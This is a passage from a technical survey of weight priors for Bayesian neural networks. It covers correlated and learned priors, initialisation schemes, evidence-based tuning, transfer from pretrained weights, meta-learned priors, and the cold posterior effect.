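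Brightness and fog corruptions needed a different prior. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. The MNIST brightness corruption shifts the average input by 1.44 standard deviations. For a 5×5 filter with independent weights of variance 0.01, the sum has standard deviation 0.5, so the output typically shifts by about 0.72, which can switch a ReLU channel off across the whole image. Izmailov and colleagues therefore multiplied the Gaussian prior by a Laplace density on each filter's sum. The network with this prior matched or beat MAP on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and one that reduces the image to its edges.

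The exponential spatial prior has the opposite effect, because it makes the variance of a 3×3 filter's sum 2.8 times larger. A modeller who expects changes in brightness should combine it with a penalty on the filter's sum.

The data-covariance prior also assumes that directions in which the inputs vary a lot are the useful ones, which can be false. Along a principal component where the inputs have variance $v$, the weights have variance of about $\alpha v$, so the component contributes about $\alpha v^2$ to the variance of each unit's sum. A component with ten times the variance of another therefore contributes a hundred times as much. In an experiment where ten added pixels revealed the digit's class during training but not at test time, the prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. The added pixels were part of the largest components.

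Initialisers raise the same issue if training uses no weight decay, because the weights on black pixels then keep their starting values. When Izmailov and colleagues varied the range of a uniform initialiser from 0.001 to 1, networks with smaller starting weights were more robust to most corruptions.

### Random orthogonal matrices

Some initialisers also give up independence, usually to make training faster. According to Trockman, Willmott and Kolter's *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022), Saxe and colleagues proposed random orthogonal matrices as starting weights in 2013. Drawing one involves taking a square matrix of independent Gaussians, applying the QR decomposition, which splits it into an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and a triangular matrix $R$, and flipping the signs of the columns of $Q$ so that the diagonal of $R$ is positive.

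The entries of a random $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix have mean zero, variance $1/n$ and no correlation with one another, but they are dependent because the squares in each row and column add up to 1. The squares of two entries in the same row have correlation $-1/(n-1)$, which is about −0.01 for 100 units.

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every signal exactly, whereas a Gaussian matrix preserves the squared length only on average. In a linear network with 50 Gaussian layers of 100 units, the squared length of a signal typically falls to 60% of its original value, and about a third of networks differ from this by a factor of more than 2.7. Orthogonal weights help ReLU networks less, because each ReLU still removes a random part of the signal. An orthogonal layer of $n$ ReLU units multiplies the kurtosis of the output by $(1+5/n)/(1+2/n)$, compared with $1+5/n$ for a Gaussian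 layer. With 10 units, the factors are 1.25 and 1.5.

A prior restricted to orthogonal matrices is awkward to use in a Bayesian network. These matrices form a curved surface in weight space, so the prior has no ordinary density and an HMC sampler would have to stay on the surface. Every $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix has squared norm $n$, so the weight decay penalty is constant and the data cannot change the layer's overall scale unless the model has a separate scale parameter. In a wide network, the kernel depends on the weights only through their variances and covariances, so the functions are nearly the same as under independent Gaussian weights with the same variance. It makes more sense to start the sampler from orthogonal weights and use a Gaussian prior.

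### Filters drawn from a measured covariance

Trockman and colleagues studied networks with large filters, one for each channel. They trained a network, computed the covariance matrix of the filters in each layer, and drew the starting filters of a new network from a Gaussian with that covariance. Covariances from a network with 32 filters per layer gave better results for a 256-filter network than covariances from another 256-filter network. Covariances from an 8-layer network also worked well for a 32-layer one.

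A full covariance for 9×9 filters has 3,321 distinct entries. Replacing it with the matrix normal form, using the same 9×9 covariance for rows and columns (45 entries), raised accuracy slightly. The researchers then devised a covariance formula that needs no trained network. It concentrates the variance near the centre of the filter, correlates neighbouring weights, and makes the filters more spread out in deeper layers.

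The table shows ImageNet accuracy after 50 epochs. Networks with frozen filters keep the filters at their starting values and train all their other weights. The two numbers in a ConvMixer's name are the number of filters per layer and the number of layers.

| Network | Standard start | Correlated start | Standard, frozen | Correlated, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer-512/12 | 67.0% | 67.3% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
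| ConvMixer-512/32 | 65.0% | 68.8% | 55.8% | 66.6% |
| ConvMixer-1024/32 | 72.2% | 75.0% | 64.9% | 73.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 70.0% | 68.1% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.0% | 77.1% | 64.2% | 74.6% |

Deeper networks gained the most. With 150 epochs of training, the gains for two large networks shrank to between 0.1 and 0.2 points, so the correlated initialisation mainly speeds up training. The formula worked poorly for 3×3 filters, the filter size with the best evidence for the exponential prior.

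Unlike an orthogonal matrix, this initialiser could serve directly as a prior, because it is a Gaussian with a known covariance. It has a density once a small multiple of the identity is added to the covariance to make it invertible. The frozen networks are the best evidence for using it as a prior, since they show that untrained draws already make useful filters. In ConvMixer-1024/32, frozen draws even outperformed filters trained from a standard initialisation. A wrong covariance, which ConvNeXt-Atto probably had, would be a bigger problem in a prior than in an initialiser, because long training can undo only a bad initialisation.

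Measuring the covariance on the same dataset that is later used in the likelihood would count the data twice. Using another dataset is safer and may not reduce accuracy, since covariances from networks trained on ImageNet worked better on CIFAR-10 than those from networks trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

### Attention layers that start from a trained pattern

Transformers process an input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches. An attention layer compares a "query" vector from each token with a "key" vector from every other token, then mixes the tokens' "value" vectors according to how well the queries and keys match. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, found that in trained transformers, particularly those for images, the product of the query and key weights was close to a positive multiple of the identity matrix, so a token attends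 mostly to tokens that resemble it. The product of the value and output weights was close to a negative multiple of the identity. Initialising new networks with this pattern raised accuracy by more than 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on ImageNet.

Later results are mixed. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) reports large improvements on synthetic copying tasks for Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences without attention. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) tested the attention pattern on a 400-million-parameter language model, where the best of several settings improved validation loss only marginally. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extended the approach to the fully connected layers of image networks, using weights from thousands of training runs. Giving the first weight matrix a non-zero mean sped up training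 considerably, but negatively correlating the two matrices did not help.

The attention pattern translates easily into a Gaussian prior. Let the query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$ have $k$ columns and entries of variance $v$, and let matching entries have correlation $r$ while all other pairs are independent. Then

$$E\big[QK^\top\big] = k\,v\,r\,I,$$

and each off-diagonal entry of $QK^\top$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $v\sqrt k$. With $k = 64$, $v = 1/64$ and $r = 0.5$, the diagonal averages 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries are about 0.125 in size. A correlation of −0.5 between the value and output weights gives the negative pattern. This prior is easy to sample and has a simple density, but the gains from the initialiser are only indirect evidence that it would improve a posterior.

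Weights can also be correlated between layers. In a residual network, each layer adds an update to the signal. If 100 updates are independent with equal variance, they add up to a change ten times the size of one update, and if they are identical, the change is 100 times the size. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) analyses cases in between and proves that, as depth grows, the signal follows a differential equation driven by a random process with correlated steps. Under such a prior, neighbouring layers tend to make similar updates, and as the number of layers $L$ grows, the scale of each update has to shrink faster than the usual $1/\sqrt L$.

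Correlations among the weights into a single unit change how signals from different inputs separate. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) extends the theory of order and chaos to this case. If each unit's incoming weights are negatively correlated just enough that they always sum to zero, the average activation of the previous layer cancels out. Two inputs whose signals have correlation 0.5 in one ReLU layer then have correlation 0.43 in the next, compared with 0.61 under independent weights, so depth no longer makes all inputs produce nearly the same signal. The same constraint makes sense in a prior, especially for deep networks that fail the predictive check because their outputs hardly vary between inputs.

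### Correlations between hidden units

Trained weights show how positions in a filter are correlated because each position has the same meaning in every network. The numbering of hidden units, however, is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. The unit that detects a vertical edge may be number 3 in one trained network and number 71 in another.

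Suppose that in every trained network the 100 units of a layer form 50 pairs with exactly opposite weights, at random positions. Any two given units are partners in about one network out of 99, so their correlation measured across many networks is about −0.01, which does not reveal the pairing. More generally, when units are in random positions, their average covariance must have the form $aI + b\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, so all units have the same variance and all pairs have the same covariance. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found no correlations between the channels of convolutional layers, but they point out that their method could not have detected structured ones, except at the input and output.

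Karaletsos and Bui (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights*, avoid the problem by giving every unit a random code, a short vector $z_i$ with independent standard Gaussian entries. The weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = f(z_i, z_j) + \text{noise},$$

where $f$ is one random function, drawn from a Gaussian process, for the whole network. Units with similar codes have similar weights. If the kernel is $e^{-\lVert c - c'\rVert^2/2}$ and the noise is negligible, the weights from two units to the same unit have correlation 0.61 when their codes are a distance of 1 apart, and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

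Since all codes come from the same distribution, relabelling the units does not change the prior. With one-number codes, averaging over them gives every such pair of weights a correlation of 0.58, which fits the form $aI + b\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$. Within a single draw of the codes, though, some units are nearly duplicates and others are unrelated, and the data can determine which units are similar. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 units has 200 codes in place of 10,000 separate weights.

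In a second version, the Gaussian process also takes the network's input, so the weights change from one input to the next. A periodic kernel on the input produces periodic functions. A kernel that decays with distance returns the weights to their prior far from the training data, which widens the error bars there. Karaletsos and Bui report good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs and competitive results in active learning, where the model is used to select which examples to label. They fit the codes with a mean-field approximation, which keeps correlations between weights but ignores posterior dependence between the codes.

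## Learning the prior from other data

Trockman and colleagues measured filter covariances in networks they had trained, but a prior can take much more than a covariance from earlier training. The methods in this section learn anything from one variance per layer to a complete distribution over weights, and they need more data as they learn more.

### Tuning variances by the evidence

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, write the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, as a product over the examples,

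$$p(D) = \prod_i p(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}),$$

so it measures how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. A very wide prior has low evidence because it allows many other datasets, which leaves little probability for the one that occurred.

In the single-weight model with prior variance $v$, the average of the four observations has mean 0 and variance $v + 1/4$. The observed average is 2, so the evidence is highest when this variance equals $2^2 = 4$, which gives $v = 3.75$.

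Neural networks have no such formula. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, adapted MacKay's Laplace approximation to modern networks:

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D, w_*) - \tfrac12\log\left|\tfrac{1}{2\pi}H\right|.$$

Here $w_*$ is the MAP estimate and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at that point. Suppose the $d$ weights of a layer share the prior variance $\sigma^2$. If we hold the curvature of the likelihood fixed, the approximate evidence is highest when

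$$\sigma^2 = \frac1d\Big(\lVert w_*\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,C\Big),$$

where $w_*$ now means the layer's own weights and $C$ is their block of $H^{-1}$, the approximate posterior covariance. The best variance is therefore the average squared weight under the posterior. In the single-weight model, starting from $v = 1$, the posterior has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2, so the formula gives 1.6² + 0.2 = 2.76. Repeating the calculation gives 3.59, then 3.73, and it converges to 3.75.

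Immer and colleagues instead use gradient steps to raise the estimated evidence. On image data, they train the weights as usual and take 100 steps on the variances every ten epochs. The full matrix $H$ is too large to store. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 units, one version of the method replaces a 10,000 × 10,000 block of $H$ with two 100 × 100 matrices. Training then takes about twice as long, and a search on validation data could try only two settings in the same time.

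The table gives test accuracy without random crops or flips. The baselines used a prior variance that earlier work had chosen by cross-validation, except for the residual network, which used published settings.

| Data and network | Baseline | One variance per layer, tuned by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 91.4% | 92.1% |
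| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.7% | 86.1% |

With random crops and flips, the residual baseline matched the method's accuracy but still had worse calibration. The method also did well on six of eight small regression datasets. On one of the other two, its most exact version had a test negative log likelihood of 5.89, far worse than the 1.01 from a cross-validated Laplace approximation.

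In a ReLU network without biases, the evidence depends on the layer variances only through their product. Tuning the variances can find a good product, but its split between the layers depends on where the optimiser started.

### When the evidence misleads

The evidence measures how well the prior predicts the data, but practitioners usually want to know how well the posterior predicts new data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that these are different questions. In the single-weight model, the evidence is 18 times higher at $v = 1$ than at $v = 10{,}000$. Yet the wide prior does not make the posterior worse, since the posterior mean is almost exactly the observed average of 2. Almost all of the difference in evidence comes from the first observation, which the wide prior predicts badly.

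Their partial remedy is a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first factors of the product and scores only the later examples. Suppose the first two observations and the last two each average 2. On the last two alone, the wide prior scores higher by a factor of 1.2.

A wrong likelihood causes a more serious error. Suppose a model has many weights whose true values are all zero, and the data give an independent estimate of each. The likelihood sets the noise variance of these estimates to 1, but the real variance is 4. The mean square of the estimates is then about 4, so the evidence is highest at a prior variance of about 3. The posterior mean of each weight is about three quarters of its estimate, although every estimate is pure noise.

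Immer and colleagues ranked about 40 networks on CIFAR-10 by their evidence and by their test accuracy, and the rankings had a correlation of 97%. On FashionMNIST the correlation was 69%. Lotfi and colleagues found cases where evidence and generalisation are negatively correlated, and they consider the Laplace estimate of the evidence unsuitable for choosing architectures or hyperparameters in modern networks. Arbel and colleagues note that the estimate describes only one peak of the posterior and is sensitive to the prior variance, but they still consider the evidence a reasonable guide overall. That sensitivity is useful for choosing the variance, but held-out data are safer for comparing very different priors.

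### Fitting the prior to trained weights

The update for $\sigma^2$ is a case of expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring unknown quantities and refitting the model's parameters to them. If the prior has parameters $\theta$, one round consists of two steps:

1. Find the posterior over the weights under the current prior, $p(w \mid D, \theta_{t-1})$.
2. Choose the $\theta_t$ that maximises the average of $\log p(w \mid \theta)$ over that posterior.

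Once the weights are known, the likelihood does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the second step, which reduces to fitting a distribution to a set of weights. For a zero-mean Gaussian, the fitted variance is the average squared weight, as before.

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* uses this argument to justify studying trained networks. SGD replaces the first step by supplying the weights, and a person replaces the second by examining them and choosing a family of priors. The study went through these steps once and found the heavy tails and spatial correlations described in earlier sections.

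Using trained weights instead of posterior samples leaves out the posterior variance. The effect is small in the single-weight model, where the first update changes from 2.76 to 2.56. In a large network, the data leave most directions in weight space unconstrained, and the correct update keeps the prior variance unchanged in those directions. Using weights trained with decay would push that variance towards zero, while using weights trained without decay would set it to the initialiser's variance. The study trained without decay, so it was sensible to copy only the shape of the distribution and not its fitted scale. The study also acknowledges some risk of overfitting, but argues that Bayesian neural networks usually underfit.

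### Centring the prior on pretrained weights

A prior can also take its mean from an earlier network. *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (2019) trains an ordinary network first and centres a Gaussian on its weights. The initial standard deviation of each weight's distribution is a fixed fraction of the weight's size. At 10%, a weight of 0.5 gets a standard deviation of 0.05 and a weight of 0.001 gets 0.0001. If a prior kept these standard deviations, weights that were near zero in the first network would stay near zero.

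Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, learn the covariance as well as the mean, so that a network trained on one task (the source) can help with another (the target):

1. Continue training the source network for a few epochs and fit a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits, using the SWAG method. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank matrix, which captures a few directions in which many weights vary together.
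2. Discard the output layer, and multiply $\Sigma$ by a number $\lambda \ge 1$ chosen on held-out target data.
3. Use the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\lambda\Sigma$ as the prior for the remaining weights on the target task, with a zero-mean Gaussian for the new output layer.

The low-rank part matters because the source task often determines combinations of weights more precisely than individual ones. For example, if the source task leaves $w_1 + w_2$ with variance 0.01 and $w_1 - w_2$ with variance 2, each weight has variance of about 0.5. A diagonal prior keeps the variance of each weight but loses their correlation, so the variance of the sum becomes about 1, roughly 100 times too large. In the experiments, accuracy rose steeply as the rank increased from zero and then levelled off at a fairly low rank.

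The multiplier $\lambda$ is necessary because the source data can determine a weight precisely for the source task but leave its best value for the target task uncertain. Suppose the source data give a weight posterior mean 2 and variance 0.001, but the target task needs a weight of 3. After four target observations averaging 3, with noise variance 1, the posterior mean is 2.004 if $\lambda = 1$ and 2.8 if $\lambda = 1{,}000$. As $\lambda$ grows further, the mean approaches 3 and the benefit of pretraining disappears. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that too small a $\lambda$ was much more harmful than too large a one. A single multiplier is also crude because it widens the prior by the same factor in every direction. A direction that the source task fixed very tightly therefore stays tight relative to the rest, even if it is the one that has to change.

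### Pretrained weights as a start or as a prior

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as starting weights, so they affect the result mainly in directions that the target data do not constrain. Any ordinary weight decay works against them even there, because it pulls towards zero and not towards $\mu$. With the learned prior, the penalty in MAP training becomes

$$\frac12 (w-\mu)^\top(\lambda\Sigma)^{-1}(w-\mu),$$

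which pulls towards the pretrained weights throughout training, strongly in directions that the source task determined and weakly in others. Elastic weight consolidation, a technique that stops networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones, uses the same kind of penalty with a diagonal matrix.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared the two uses with a 50-layer residual network pretrained on ImageNet and four target datasets. Sampling the posterior under the learned prior gave the best accuracy, followed by MAP training with the same prior, ordinary fine-tuning, and zero-mean priors. The learned prior helped most at intermediate amounts of target data. It also beat an ensemble of fine-tuned networks of equal size, whose members make overly similar predictions because they all start from the same weights and tend to stay near one another. The gains were smaller for labelling each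 pixel of an image. On the Pascal VOC dataset, the standard overlap score rose from 73.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 74.2 with the best learned prior.

Learning the prior takes about as much compute as 30 epochs of pretraining, but it only has to be done once. MAP training with it then takes no more compute than fine-tuning, so even someone who doesn't want to sample from the posterior could use the prior.

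A current benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version. For ImageNet, the Bayesian network's prior has a mean equal to the pretrained weights and a standard deviation of 0.05 for every weight. For CIFAR-10, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the network trains from scratch. Both networks use mean-field variational inference. In the table, the first score for each dataset is the average accuracy as the model declines to answer a growing share of its least certain cases. The second measures how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance level.

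| Method | ImageNet, declining | ImageNet, unfamiliar | CIFAR-10, declining | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.835 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |

The Bayesian network performs as well as the ordinary one on ImageNet and clearly worse on CIFAR-10. The pretrained means may explain the difference, but the datasets, architectures and training schedules also differ.

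A standard deviation of 0.05 is large compared with the 0.021 that He's rule gives for starting weights in a 3×3 convolution with 512 input channels, so the noise in random draws from this prior would swamp the pretrained weights of such a layer. The approximate posterior avoids this by starting with a standard deviation of 0.001. The benchmark also combined ten Bayesian networks, each with a different prior standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15. Together they scored 0.934 and 0.823, close to the ensemble's scores, though this may be due more to averaging ten separately trained networks than to varying the prior.

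### A generative model of filters

Instead of keeping one network's weights, a prior can describe what trained filters look like in general. Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2019), in *The Deep Weight Prior*, assume that networks with the same architecture learn similar filters on similar datasets. They train several source networks, collect the filters from each layer, and fit a variational autoencoder to them. This is a pair of networks, one that compresses a filter into a short code $z$ and one that turns a code back into a filter. The prior for a filter $w$ is then

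$$p(w) = \int p(w \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

where $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. It can represent edges, blobs and other patterns that a single Gaussian cannot, but it treats different filters as independent. Two details of the preparation mattered. The source networks needed weight decay, which made their filters less noisy, and the team removed filters with very small norms because these made the autoencoder harder to train.

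Sampling from this distribution is easy: draw a code and decode it. That is all an initialiser requires. A prior also needs a density, and the integral over $z$ has no closed form. Atanov and colleagues therefore train another network $r(z \mid w)$ to guess the code from the filter, and use the bound

$$\log p(w) \ge E_{r(z\mid w)}\big[\log p(w\mid z) + \log p(z) - \log r(z\mid w)\big].$$

If the guesses are poor, the bound is too low, and variational inference penalises departures from the prior more than it should.

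The learned model was tested both as a prior and as an initialiser. One prior was learned from notMNIST, a set of images of letters, and used in a classifier of handwritten digits. Another was learned from CIFAR-100 and used for CIFAR-10. With between 50 and 1,000 training examples, the learned prior gave higher average accuracy than a standard Gaussian prior. As an initialiser, the model made ordinary convolutional networks train faster. When the filters were frozen at their starting values, draws from the model worked far better than Glorot's initialisation and almost as well as copying trained filters directly. The learned distribution worked in both roles, but the source and target datasets were similar, and the Gaussian baseline had a fixed variance of 1.

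### A prior learned across many datasets

Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, learn a prior over all the weights from a collection of related datasets. This is meta-learning, in which each training example is a whole dataset, or task. The difficulty is that every task has its own posterior, and running inference on each one from scratch would take too long. They train auxiliary networks that do the inference in a single pass:

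1. For each layer, an auxiliary network takes a training example $(x, y)$ and produces a made-up target for that layer's units, together with a noise level.
2. Given the signals from the layer before, finding the layer's weights is now Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact Gaussian answer. If a unit's weights have prior mean $m_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, $\Phi$ holds the incoming signals, $t$ the made-up targets and $\Lambda$ the inverse noise variances, the posterior covariance is $S = (\Sigma_0^{-1} + \Phi^\top\Lambda\Phi)^{-1}$ and the mean is $S(\Sigma_0^{-1}m_0 + \Phi^\top\Lambda t)$.
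3. Draw the layer's weights from this Gaussian, compute its signals, and move to the next layer.

Training adjusts the auxiliary networks and the prior's means and covariances together across all tasks. It maximises the probability of held-back points in each task plus the usual variational lower bound on the evidence. Afterwards, any other inference method can use the learned prior.

Rochussen and Fortuin first tested whether good weight priors exist. They learned priors from sawtooth functions, step functions and artificial heart signals, and functions drawn from these priors were almost indistinguishable from those in the data. A version with attention layers, trained on MNIST digits represented as functions from pixel position to brightness, produced many recognisable digits. All these priors were Gaussian, so the Gaussian family is far less restrictive than its standard zero-mean form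 suggests.

The single unit $f(x) = \tanh(100x + b)$ shows why. Suppose the weight 100 has almost no variance and the bias $b$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 50. Every draw is then a sharp step from −1 to 1, at a random position with standard deviation 0.5. The weights with tiny variance encode what all the tasks share, while the few with large variance encode how they differ. A zero-mean prior cannot fix any weight at a non-zero value.

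The next experiment compared the learned priors with a standard one, in which the weights are independent with variance inversely proportional to layer width. It tested six inference methods, including HMC and mean-field variational inference, on three artificial problems and one real one, predicting rainfall around Switzerland. The test tasks contained no observations from inside Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but results still differed considerably between inference methods, so a good prior does not make up for poor inference.

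These experiments show that good weight priors exist for problems with many related datasets, mostly for small networks. They don't provide a way to find such a prior from a single dataset, as Rochussen and Fortuin acknowledge. Their inference also requires a lot of computation in wide networks.

### Checking a learned prior on held-out tasks

Using the same labels in the prior and in the likelihood makes the posterior too narrow. In the single-weight model, reusing the posterior as the prior for the same four observations moves its mean from 1.6 to 1.78 and its variance from 0.2 to 0.11, which would be correct for eight observations. Tuning a few variances by the evidence does little harm of this kind, because they can store far less about the data than a million prior means can. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues consider a learned prior legitimate as long as it does not come from exactly the labelled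 data used in the likelihood. The ImageNet network in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues fails this condition because its prior means come from training on ImageNet. When no other dataset is available, one can learn the prior on half the examples and compute the posterior from the rest.

With several source datasets, a learned prior can be tested directly by leaving out each dataset in turn, learning the prior from the others, and comparing it on the left-out dataset with a zero-mean Gaussian of tuned variance. The comparison should cover several training set sizes, because a prior that is too narrow helps when there are few observations and hurts when there are more. In the transfer example, where the true weight is 3, the learned prior with mean 2 and variance 0.001 has a lower expected error than a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 after one or two observations, and a higher one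 from the third onwards. With the learned prior, moving the estimate halfway from 2 to 3 would take 1,000 observations.

If the datasets in the collection are all alike, each left-out dataset will resemble the others, and the test will give little evidence of how well the prior works on a target that differs from them. Leaving out the least similar dataset gives a better idea of performance on such a target.

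A prior can also overfit to the tasks it is learned from if they are too few or too similar, as Fortuin warns. For example, suppose a weight varies across tasks with variance 1, and we estimate its mean and variance from two tasks by maximum likelihood. The variance estimate will be below 0.1 about a third of the time, but almost never with ten tasks. One remedy is a hyperprior, a distribution over the prior's parameters, which researchers have used to learn Gaussian process priors from as few as five tasks.

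Rochussen and Fortuin instead learn the prior for only some of the weights, starting from the first layer, and keep a standard Gaussian for the others. On the abalone data, with males and females as the two training tasks and infants as the test task, the fully learned prior overfitted, and learning 80% of it worked best. On gene-expression data with ten training tasks, the best fraction was 50%. Both fractions were the best on the test task, which a practitioner could not have used to choose them. Choosing the fraction properly requires holding out another task, which for the abalone data would leave only one for learning the prior.

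## Testing whether the prior made a difference

A prior affects predictions only through the posterior, which for a neural network can only be approximated in practice. Bad predictions from a Bayesian network may come from the prior, the likelihood or the inference method. If changing the prior makes no difference, the prior may be unimportant, or the inference method may be too crude to reflect the change. The dispute over the cold posterior effect is the best-documented attempt to tell these explanations apart.

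### The case against the Gaussian prior

Wenzel and colleagues studied a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews, both with a standard Gaussian prior. At $T = 1$, both predicted worse than the same networks trained by SGD. On CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly below $T = 0.1$ and still beat SGD at $T = 0.0001$. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier SG-MCMC papers had also cooled their posteriors, using temperatures from 1/5 to below 1/1000, in one case because of a coding mistake.

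Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler before attributing the cold posterior effect to the model. The sampler gives every weight a momentum, and the temperature estimated from the size of the momenta matched the intended one. They also generated artificial data from small networks drawn from the prior. The prior and likelihood are then correct by construction, so $T = 1$ must be best on average, and any cold posterior effect would come from the inference. SG-MCMC and HMC agreed closely, and both did best at $T = 1$. These networks had only ten units per layer, so the test is weak evidence that SG-MCMC is accurate for a residual network.

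Another experiment tested whether the sampler destroys a useful bias that SGD inherits from its starting weights. The residual network was trained with SGD, sampled for 500 epochs, and then trained with SGD again, which restored its original accuracy. Losing the influence of the initialiser therefore does not seem to explain the poor results at $T = 1$.

That left the prior and the likelihood. Besides the prior predictive check, which the standard Gaussian failed, Wenzel and colleagues had three results on the prior:

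- The cold posterior effect appeared at every prior variance they tried, from 0.001 to 10.
- In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider.
- With small training sets, the Bayesian text classifier deteriorated faster than SGD, as a bad prior would predict, but the Bayesian image classifier deteriorated more slowly.

They concluded that the prior was probably involved but perhaps not the only cause, and that rescaling its variance would not fix it.

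### HMC and data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the IMDB experiment with HMC at temperatures from 0.03 to 10. $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log likelihood, and colder posteriors only slightly improved calibration. They ran a single chain of 40 samples at each temperature, but the result fits their rerun of the original SG-MCMC code on IMDB. With its default settings, that code reached 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$, compared with the published 81%.

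They did reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10 with that code, then looked for its cause by switching off one component at a time. The table shows test accuracy. Filter response normalisation replaces batch normalisation, as it did in their HMC runs.

| Normalisation | Random crops and flips | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
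| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior helps only when the training data are augmented with random crops and flips, whichever normalisation the network uses. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) likewise report in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that removing augmentation nearly eliminates the benefit of cooling in all of Wenzel and colleagues' examples.

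### Is augmentation the fault or the better model?

Augmentation makes the likelihood invalid. At each step, the sampler uses a randomly altered copy of an image, so over many steps it uses the average log likelihood of the copies. Suppose a two-class network gives one copy the scores (10, −10) and another copy of the same image the scores (−1, 1). The probability of the first class is about 1 for the first copy and 0.12 for the second. Averaging the log probabilities for each class and exponentiating gives 0.35 for the first class and 0.00004 for the second. These don't add up to 1, so they are not valid class probabilities.

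Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, replaced this with two proper likelihoods. One averages the class probabilities over the copies, which gives 0.56 and 0.44 in the example. The other averages the scores and converts the result to probabilities, which gives the first class 0.9999. With a small fixed set of altered copies per image, they could compute both likelihoods exactly.

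The cold posterior effect persisted in the residual network on CIFAR-10 under these likelihoods, except when the scores were averaged over a fixed set of copies, which performed much worse than the other versions. An invalid likelihood is therefore not the whole explanation. Nabarro and colleagues also tentatively suggest that the absence of the effect without augmentation could be an artefact of using a worse model. They reason that Bayes' rule guarantees good predictions at $T = 1$ only for the right model, and that augmentation improves predictions so much that a model with it is probably closer to right. In the table above, the best result comes from combining augmentation and cooling.

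Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trace the error to the correlation between copies of the same image. Cooling approximates the posterior of a model that includes this correlation, and in simplified settings matches it exactly. If they are right, $T < 1$ compensates for a misspecified likelihood and is not evidence against the prior.

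### Clean labels and overstated noise

A likelihood can also be wrong because the labels are cleaner than it assumes. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, considers datasets whose curators keep an image only if several people agree on its label. If the network gives a class probability $p$, then $S$ independent labellers all choose it with probability $p^S$. The log likelihood should then be multiplied by $S$, which is the same as a temperature of about $1/S$ on the likelihood. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, seven labellers would all choose it only 48% of the time, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than a single label.

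In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) found little sign in practice that curation makes cooling helpful. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, are both curated, yet $T = 1$ was close to optimal on both without data augmentation. They then simulated curation, using copies of a trained network as labellers. Cooling helped only when they curated the test set as well as the training set.

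Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors greatly overestimate the label noise in clean benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR. For Gaussian process regression, they show that every temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior under a modified prior, so tuning the temperature amounts to using data to tune the prior.

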